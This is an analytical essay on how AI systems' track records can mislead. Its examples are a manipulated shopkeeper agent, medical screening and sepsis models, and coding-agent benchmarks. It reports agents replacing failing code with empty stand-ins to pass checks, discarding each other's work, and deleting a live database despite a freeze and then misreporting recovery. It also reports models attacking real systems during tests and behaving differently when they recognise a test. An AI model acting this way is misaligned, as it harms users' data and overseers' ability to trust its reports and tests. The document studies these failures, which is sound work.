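A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, supervised Claudius as chief executive. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up an item's full price, whereas a discount gives up only part. Anthropic suspects that Cash was a poor check because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

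Customers could still fool the new setup. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had backed one name. Claudius accepted the claim, then confused the vote on a name with a vote on who should hold the job, and announced that a member of staff had become chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to reverse the decision. Other customers tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

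In another case, both agents were ready to accept a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. An employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. The shop's profit figures would not show that a person had prevented the mistake.

Anthropic then let reporters in the Wall Street Journal newsroom test the setups from both phases, and they found creative ways to get goods for free. This tested resistance to manipulation better than another month in Anthropic's office would have, because employees there had largely stopped trying. Fewer successful tricks can mean that a system has become harder to fool or that people have lost interest in trying.

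The project is evidence only that better models, tools and procedures together made Claude a much more competent shopkeeper when customers acted in good faith, but helped less when they didn't. Anthropic had added no special defences against manipulation and hadn't trained a model for the job, so the results don't show how well a purpose-built system would do. Sonnet 4.5 is also well behind the best models of December 2026.

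### Failure rates when people look for failures

Suppose customers can make 1,000 kinds of request, and an AI shopkeeper handles 999 of them correctly but always gives away the goods on the other one. If customers make every kind equally often, it fails on 0.1% of requests.

Now suppose 50 people each try ten different requests a day, hoping to get something for nothing. With 500 attempts a day, they will probably find the weak spot within a week. Once one of them tells the others, all 50 can keep making the same request, and their success rate rises from 0.1% to 100% even though the shopkeeper is as capable as it was before.

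Reweighting gives the right answer here only if testers know in advance which request people will find. Without that knowledge, they need a bound that holds for any mix of cases, like Bishop and Povyakalo's. But testers can list the inputs to a reactor's shutdown system much more easily than the stories a customer might invent.

People who look for mistakes also prefer the expensive ones. A random error by Claudius might cost the shop a bag of crisps, but someone who has learned how to get free goods will ask for a tungsten cube. Such people can therefore increase both the number of failures and the harm from each, and a record from honest customers underestimates both. This undermines premises 2 and 4 of the argument from past automation.

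### Why spam filters and fraud detection still work

The email filters that Narayanan and Kapoor cite are useful despite determined opponents, and so is the software banks use to spot stolen cards. Both are strong evidence that automation can work on adversarial tasks.

Part of the explanation is that a filter doesn't have to stop every attack. It only has to make attacking unprofitable. An attempt is worth making when:

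chance of success × gain from success > cost of the attempt

Suppose a spam message costs a hundredth of a cent to send and earns two hundredths of a cent, on average, if it reaches an inbox. Without a filter, the sender doubles their money. With a filter that misses 1% of the messages, they earn back only a fiftieth of what they spend. The campaign would make a profit only if the filter missed more than half of them.

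Requesting an offer on a house takes a few minutes, and even a 1% chance that the buyer will overpay by $15,000 is worth $150 to the seller. A homeowner can therefore gain from an error rate that is too low for a spammer to profit from.

Developers of spam and fraud filters also learn about mistakes quickly. Spammers have to repeat themselves to make money, which helps developers recognise a new trick. Recipients mark messages as spam and cardholders dispute payments, which gives developers new examples for updating the filters. Zillow, by contrast, might not learn that it had overpaid for a house until it resold the house months later, by which time it could have bought thousands more.

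Limits on the harm from each mistake help too. A bank can block a card after a suspicious payment, ask the customer to confirm a large one, or pass a doubtful case to its staff. A missed spam message usually wastes a few seconds of the recipient's time. Once Zillow had overpaid for a house, it had no comparable way to limit the loss.

The record of these systems is also more relevant than the Zestimate's, because it was set while people were trying to beat them. It is evidence that a filter will stay useful if its developers keep updating it and the limits on losses remain in place. Without updates, a filter that stopped 99% of last year's spam will stop less of next year's if spammers have time to learn what gets through.

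## Medical AI: breast screening and sepsis alerts

A medical AI's record can mislead because it depends on which patients the system sees and on what their doctors have already noticed. This is true even though tumours and infections, unlike house sellers and bargain-hunting customers, don't seek out a machine's weak spots. AI for breast screening did well in a large randomised trial by Swedish researchers. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but outside tests later found it much less accurate than its developer had reported.

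### The Swedish mammography trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this double reading with a system in which software decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden.

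After a radiographer had taken each woman's scan, a computer randomly assigned her to one of the two arrangements. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring below 10, and two read scans scoring 10. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the scan without them. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for further tests.

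The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Figures on false alarms and workload come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and either before the next screening or within two years.

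| | AI group | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

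The AI group's rate of interval cancers was also 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as an effect of the AI, which it may be, but the data are consistent with anything from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded.

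The gap between 80.5% and 73.8% may overstate the AI group's advantage. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer found afterwards. The 65 extra cancers could be due to chance, or they could be cancers that would otherwise have appeared after the two years. Some may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. If all 65 were harmless, leaving them out would lower the AI group's share found at screening to 273 of 355, or 77%.

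Hernström and colleagues found some evidence against that explanation. There was no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in the lowest grade. The next round of screening should show how many of the extra cancers were caught early.

### Low-risk and high-risk scans

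Transpara's scores sharply separated scans with a high risk of cancer from those with a low risk. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, gives the number of cancers found at each risk level in the AI group.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found at screening | Scans per cancer |
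|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If a hospital judged the software only on the scans it scored from 1 to 7, and treated each of those scores as "no cancer", the software would appear to be right 99.98% of the time. But a program that marked every scan as clear would be right more than 99% of the time, because screening found cancer in only about six women in a thousand.

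The software's results were much less impressive on the scans it rated most suspicious. It flagged about 1% of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Over the whole trial, they called back only 38.9% of them. If the software had recalled every woman in this group by itself, false alarms could have risen by about half. The radiologists overruled the software in these cases, which kept its false alarms out of the trial's results.

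The 99.98% is also too high because it counts only the cancers radiologists found. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* looked back at 1,254 cancers from another programme, using an AI system that also scored scans from 1 to 10. Only 3% of the cancers found at screening had scores of 1 to 7, compared with 36% of the interval cancers. Some of those tumours were probably not yet visible, but Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier scan.

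A machine's success rate on the scans it clears can therefore differ greatly from its success rate on the others, and can leave out mistakes that are discovered only later. The Swedish researchers avoided this problem by comparing the whole screening arrangements, including cancers found and missed at every level of risk.

### What random assignment settles

When two groups have different results, the difference has two possible sources, apart from chance:

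observed difference = effect of the arrangement + effect of having different cases

The second part was large for Tesla's Autopilot because drivers used the system mostly on safer roads, but it should be close to zero in the Swedish trial. A computer made the assignment, so nobody could send the easy scans to the AI group. Only 172 of 106,106 women declined to take part, too few for self-selection to matter much. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read.

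The researchers also counted the 368 scans that Transpara failed to score in the AI group's results, even though those scans went to ordinary double reading. Tesla's record, by contrast, leaves out the miles for which drivers switched the system off. Two years of follow-up added to the study's data most of the cancers that screening had missed.

Because the women were randomly assigned, the selection objection does not hold for this task and this population. The AI arrangement did well on a fair sample of the women who come for screening in southwest Sweden, including those whose scans were hard to read.

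The objection applies again when someone extends the result to other programmes. All the scans came from one make of scanner, and the radiologists worked at a single centre. Most were very experienced, and they called back fewer women than is usual internationally. A programme with different scanners or less experienced staff might get different results. The AI arrangement could also be worse at detecting a particular kind of cancer, despite the overall gain. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the other group, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

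The trial also did not test AI working alone, since at least one radiologist read every scan. The results of radiologists and AI working together may also change over time. The AI group's lead in cancers found grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% overall, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software and trust it more. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could eventually lead radiologists to rely on it too much.

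A trial also does not correct for the choice of task. Transpara's developers had more than 200,000 examinations for training and testing, with biopsy results for more than 10,000 marked cancers. Few diagnoses have so many past cases with such clear answers, so success in breast screening is weak evidence of how well AI will perform on diagnoses that lack them.

### Epic's original sepsis model

Sepsis develops over hours, its early symptoms are vague, and no single test confirms it, so detecting it is closer to a hard-to-specify task. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half of US patients, released a model that regularly recalculated each hospital patient's risk of sepsis.

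Researchers usually judge such a model by the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scores would give 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83% for its model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and got 63%. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. With a typical alert setting, the outcome was:

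- The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total.
- It was right in 843 of them, or 12%.
- It missed 1,709 cases of sepsis, or 67%.
- In only 183 of the 843 correct alerts had doctors failed to give antibiotics in time.

In the other 660, the patient received timely antibiotics anyway.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic had built a model "to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians". Such data would mostly leave out cases that doctors missed. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition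 of sepsis wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

The model also used antibiotic orders as a clue. A prediction based on these orders can be quite accurate, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to treat an infection, because the doctor already suspects one. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients that measured how much the model gained from such suspicions. The model scored 87% when the researchers used its predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

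Human rescues hide a machine's errors, whereas here doctors' work gave the machine successes it hadn't earned.

Epic used data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but adding more cases with the same labels would not have fixed the flaw. Michigan was not an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports a combined result of 65% from three outside studies, with very large differences between hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and having several illnesses at once were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

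### The second version

These results are now mostly out of date as a guide to what such software can do, but they are still relevant to what hospitals use. Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still had the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new versions of Epic's model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version scored 82% to 92%, depending on the system, and the old one 65% to 84%. Epic had reported 83% to 86% for the new version, so this time the developer's figures were fairly close to the results elsewhere. The new version still scored 80% to 90% when the researchers counted only predictions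 made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

Most alerts would still be false. At a setting that catches 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients later developed sepsis.

Even the 60% leaves some patients out. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis within that hour without one. At Michigan these made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed gives:

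0.60 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.42

The model would then catch 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that an alert would have added little.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the mix of patients affects the model's measured performance. The researchers ran the new version at a group of Boston-area hospitals without showing its output to doctors. It scored 89% over 198,494 encounters, but in about two thirds of them the patient went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who accounted for three quarters of the sepsis cases, it scored 75%.

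The model will usually give a patient with sepsis a higher score than someone with a sprained ankle. Once people with minor injuries have gone home, it has to distinguish patients with sepsis from others who are also seriously ill. The 89% figure is correct for everyone who arrives, but a doctor on a ward who relied on it would expect too much. The overall figure also depended on how sepsis was defined, ranging from 85% to 94% under three standard definitions.

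Both sepsis studies measured how well the alerts predict sepsis, but neither tested whether they save lives. The Swedish trial did compare outcomes for patients with and without the AI. Dutta and colleagues cite one hospital study in which deaths from sepsis fell after the original model's alerts began. However, it compared patients before and after the change, and staff may have started to recognise milder cases, which would lower the death rate by itself.

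### Comparing doctors and machines on the same cases

Doctors also do worse on hard cases, so a machine's failures on them are not in themselves a reason to leave the work to people. The choice should depend on who does better on the same cases, and overall error rates can give the wrong answer. If a clinic gave most of its easy scans to a machine and most of its hard ones to radiologists, the machine could have a lower overall error rate even if radiologists were better at reading the same scans.

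| | Error rate on easy scans | Error rate on hard scans | Scans read | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 2% | 20% | 900 easy, 100 hard | 3.8% |
| Radiologists | 1% | 10% | 100 easy, 900 hard | 9.1% |

Judged by overall error rate, the machine appears more than twice as good as the radiologists, although its error rate is twice theirs on both easy and hard scans. If the clinic used the overall rates to justify giving the machine the hard scans too, errors on those scans would double.

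*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* avoids this mistake by comparing an AI system with radiologists on the same 249,402 Danish screenings. The researchers set the software to catch the same share of cancers as the first radiologist to read each scan. Of the 2,033 cancers, the radiologists flagged 1,291 and the software flagged 1,292, but the software raised slightly more false alarms.

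The radiologists and the software did not flag the same cancers. Radiologists flagged more of the cancers found at screening (1,252 against 1,166), while the software flagged more of the interval cancers (126 against 39). This doesn't show that the software is better at hard cases, because a cancer counts as found at screening if the programme's radiologists found it and as an interval cancer if they didn't. Sorting cases this way is bound to favour the radiologists in the first group and the software in the second. The totals are the fairer comparison, and they were nearly equal. The software did flag some cancers that the radiologists had missed, which is encouraging because a pair of readers gains most when they make different mistakes.

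The AI and radiologists often make the same mistakes, though. In the Norwegian data, the AI gave its highest score to 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40% of the interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings. Difficulty for people was a fairly good guide to difficulty for the AI here, unlike in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with ChatGPT and school mathematics.

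Even using the same scans doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* used 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. Radiologists who read the same scans in the study without AI caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. They were presumably more suspicious because so many of the scans showed cancer. Reweighting can't correct for this, because it works only if the error rate for each kind of case stays the same when the mix changes.

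A laboratory comparison of doctors and AI can therefore misjudge the doctors, whereas the radiologists in the Swedish trial were doing their normal work. The trial's designers even hoped to benefit from this habit by showing radiologists the risk scores. They expected the radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

A fair comparison between doctors and a model is harder for sepsis, partly because doctors don't record a risk score for every patient every 15 minutes. The definition of sepsis used in the four-system study also requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected isn't counted as a case. Missing that patient doesn't count against either the doctors or the model.

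The Swedish breast-screening researchers still have the scans from the women whose radiologists worked without AI. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that the team is running the same software on those scans. The researchers will then be able to compare radiologists with and without AI on low-risk and high-risk scans separately.

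## Coding agents: passing tests, satisfying maintainers and acting on live systems

Programmers can often check a change within minutes by running tests, whereas a breast-screening programme may wait two years to learn which cancers it missed. Such quick feedback suits machine learning, and programming is now one of the jobs that AI does most. Coding agents are AI models that read and edit a program's files and run commands on a computer. Most published results on them come from tasks in which success means passing an automatic test.

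### High scores on automatic tests

For about two years, the standard measure of coding agents was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem is a real request, usually to fix a bug, that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent gets the request and the code as it was before the fix, then edits the code. Hidden tests check whether the problem is gone and whether everything else still works.

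Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on these problems in June 2026, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Decoder reported that the model scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks. The best score on that test was 23.3% eight months before a model first reached 80.3%.

High scores on one test can be a poor predictor of scores on the next. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gives results for seven models on two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through typed commands. All seven scored between 81.5% and 92.8% on version 2.1, but between 7.6% and 57.9% on version 4. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, came first on version 2.1 but scored 27.3% on version 4, less than half the score of the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

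### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Agents have also done very large jobs. Bun is a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, a language that rules out many common memory errors before a program runs. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

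Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he isn't a neutral source. But people can inspect and use the result. Willison (2026) inspected the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his computer and found that it was already running on the Rust version.

A rewrite is an unusually favourable job because the old program specifies it almost completely:

new program's output = old program's output, for every input

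If an agent is unsure what some part should do, it can read the old code. Bun also had about 60,000 tests containing more than a million checks. Sumner's team had written them in TypeScript, which neither version was written in, so the same tests could run on both. Few jobs have a more complete definition of success, apart from mathematical proofs that a computer can check. By contrast, an agent building a new feature for a customer has no working version to copy.

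The rewrite was hard for people mainly because it was long. Sumner had previously ruled it out because it would have stopped other work on Bun for a year. Success at such a job is good evidence that agents can now sustain long work, but much weaker evidence that they can handle short jobs with vague instructions.

Anthropic describes a similar success at the payments company Stripe, where Fable 5 completed a migration across a 50-million-line program in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months. A migration like this also comes with a standard for checking the result, since most of the program should behave as it did before.

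Bun's new code passed every test before Sumner accepted it, but the rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, cases where something that used to work stopped working. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the agents had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of the finished product, so the feature worked in the developers' version but broke in the users' version. Sumner's team has fixed all 19, and the new version also removes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release, so users probably ended up with a more reliable program.

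The result also reflects a good deal of human intervention. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and correcting their instructions. About two minutes into the full translation, agents began running commands that shelved or discarded one another's unfinished work, and he banned those commands. Later, when he asked them to make the code pass the Rust compiler's checks, some replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. The finished program therefore shows what agents can do with an expert supervisor and thorough review, which is how many companies would want to use them.

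### Changes that pass the tests and fail review

Most software work ends with another person's judgement. In an open-source project, the people who look after the code, called maintainers, decide whether to merge a proposed change into the program. They want the change to work, but they also have to maintain the code afterwards.

METR (2026) compared the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. They weren't told who or what had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had really merged in the past, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections must therefore reflect differences of opinion between maintainers. METR allowed for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model whose changes won acceptance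 34% of the time would get:

34% ÷ 68% = 50%

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because they broke something else or didn't fix the original problem, which the tests were supposed to catch. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many attempts went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code. The test score rose, but the share of attempts that maintainers would accept barely changed.

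The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after hearing a maintainer's objections. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the standard, and thinks better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The comparison also favors the models in one way, because METR asked the maintainers, who would normally require tests, to overlook their absence.

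The tasks were also small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison of 18 tasks. METR found some evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance was widening, but the trend mostly disappeared when only the best model of each period was included. For the models and tasks studied, test scores clearly overstated how much of the work was ready to use. The size of the gap for late-2026 models is unknown.

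### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

The tests also rejected some correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

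Many tests required details that nobody had asked for. In one problem, the tests required a function with a specific name that didn't appear in the request. An agent that fixed the bug correctly but chose a different name would fail. Other tests checked for extra features because the original developers had fixed three bugs at once, while the request described only one.

OpenAI also found that the models' training data had included some of the answers. The problems come from public projects, and developers train models on public code. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions, sometimes word for word. Memorization helps most with the flawed tests, since a model that has memorized the original solution may also reproduce the required name.

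Together these findings make very high scores suspicious. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which leaves 418 that may be sound. A model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score:

418 ÷ 500 ≈ 84%

A score of 95% means 475 solved problems, including at least 57 of the flawed ones. A strong model might guess some of the hidden requirements from the style of the surrounding code. But part of the last eleven points could easily come from memory, and nobody can tell from the score how much.

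OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Again, some tests rejected correct solutions, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers put 9.4% of all tasks in the second group.

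Errors in both directions don't necessarily cancel out. A test score has two parts:

score = share solved × share of correct solutions accepted + share not solved × share of wrong solutions accepted

Suppose the tests accept 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. An agent that solves 80% of the tasks passes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of them, which matches its true success rate. On harder tasks, where it solves only 40%, it passes 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 60%, which is 20 points too high. Tests that seem well calibrated on easy work can therefore overstate an agent's success rate on hard work, because the agent produces more wrong solutions for them to accept.

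### FrontierCode

FrontierCode is Cognition's attempt to test what maintainers want. The first version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and the marking criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the agent has to work out more for itself.

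Some criteria are "blockers", meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Automatic tests check whether the program works, and an AI model judges qualities such as readability. Agents usually also have to write their own tests, which the marking system runs on the old, faulty code. Tests that pass on that code don't detect the fault.

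One task asked for a single function to handle all of a program's warning messages. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would have seen the same text, so an ordinary test of the program's behaviour would have passed the solution. But if a developer later changed where warnings go, only the first line would move. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

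The headline results were low partly because Cognition emphasised the hardest tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest 50, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. Working backwards from these averages gives its approximate score on each third of the tasks:

| Tasks | Opus 4.8's score |
|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13% |
| Middle 50 | 55% |
| Easiest 50 | 87% |

Quoting 13% as the model's success rate at programming would be the selection error in reverse. Test designers look for tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't rank them, while employers look for tasks that models can do. Neither group's tasks are a fair sample of programmers' work.

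Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with larger changes and 43% more blockers. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That doesn't mean a maintainer would refuse just over half of its work, because:

average score = share of tasks passed × average score of the solutions that pass

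If the passing solutions met 85% of the weighted criteria on average, Fable 5.2 would have passed about 58% of the tasks.

FrontierCode 2.0 separated models that had scored similarly on version 1.1. The eight models Cognition lists scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the old version and between 17.7% and 45.5% on the new one. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, while the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 54.6% to 45.5%.

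Cognition's explanation for the lower scores is that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications, which most coding tests require, but still struggle to infer what a user wants. The new version puts more weight on thoroughness. For instance, if a request mentions a bug that also exists in a similar place nearby, the agent should fix both instances. The lower scores fit the idea that machines do worse on tasks that are hard to specify. But the tasks in version 2.0 also involve 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1, so the fall could come from size as well as vagueness.

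Cognition designed the test and sells a coding agent, but SWE-2's result makes it very unlikely that the company rigged the test in its own favour. A bigger limitation is that Cognition keeps the tasks private, which prevents models from memorising the answers but also prevents outsiders from auditing the marking as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. The research group Epoch AI labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" and *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info".

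### The jobs that agents get in practice

Besides tests, the record comes from companies that use agents in their daily work, and they choose the jobs with care. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 agents in use or on trial. The agents worked in 26 fields, including software, finance and healthcare. In 68% of cases, an agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

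Just over half of the agents mainly served the company's own employees. Teams told the researchers that they started with internal users because mistakes were less serious and staff could monitor the agent more closely. When agents served outside customers, they usually assisted an expert who checked the final output. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be this cautious about where they use AI, and the finding supports the doubt about premise 4 of the argument from past automation.

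The limit on steps matters too. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the job:

10 steps: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

100 steps: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If a person checks the work every ten steps and corrects any mistakes, a 100-step job can still succeed nearly every time. The company's records would list almost all of these jobs as finished, although the agent would fail at most of them alone. Real agents often notice and repair their own errors, so they would usually fail less often than this when working alone.

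Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, largely through their own professional networks, and agents have improved a lot since. They also sought out systems in use. A team that abandoned an unreliable agent would not be among the 86, so the study describes how successful teams work and can't show how often agents fail.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, used records of customers' agent activity to estimate that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through the company's public API. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions from limited information. Experienced users of Claude Code were more likely than beginners to let it act without approving each step, but they also interrupted it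 more often. They seem to have moved from routinely approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

The small share of irreversible actions is reassuring about present harm, but it also means the record provides little evidence about the actions where mistakes matter most. If an agent takes 10,000 actions without a serious error, only about 80 will be irreversible, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of nearly 4% on its error rate for such actions. A company that moved the agent to a job made up mostly of irreversible actions would be relying on those 80 actions as evidence of its reliability.

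### The deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. It still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

People have long deleted live databases by accident, so the situation was not new. The instruction was clear and, unlike the customers in Anthropic's shop, nobody was trying to trick the agent. Most people would call it carelessness if a human contractor had done the same, and that seems the best description here too. Replit shared the blame because its system let an agent that was still building an application reach the live data. The company responded by separating development databases from live ones.

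If the selection objection is only that machines do badly at novel, adversarial or hard-to-specify tasks, it doesn't predict this failure very well. "Don't touch the database" is about as easy to specify as a task can be. But the failure reveals a different gap in the record. In a test such as SWE-bench, each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the program and only the final code counts. An agent that wiped a database along the way would lose no marks if its code passed, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that an agent is safe around live data. The agents that discarded one another's work on Bun made a similar mistake, but Sumner was watching and they were working on a copy that he could repair.

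### Tests that reached real systems

More serious incidents came to light in 2026. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

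These cases involved both a novel situation and a bad specification. The models had instructions to attack, and those instructions gave false information about the environment. Anthropic did not accept this as a full excuse, because the models had found evidence that the systems were real, discounted it and carried on. It judged this to be reckless but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

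A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helps distinguish the two explanations. In July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model plainly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If confusion had caused the attacks, they should have become rarer, but they didn't. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. In this case, the fault must have been in how the model weighed the task against the harm.

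Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, and the tests would then be an unrepresentative sample of situations.

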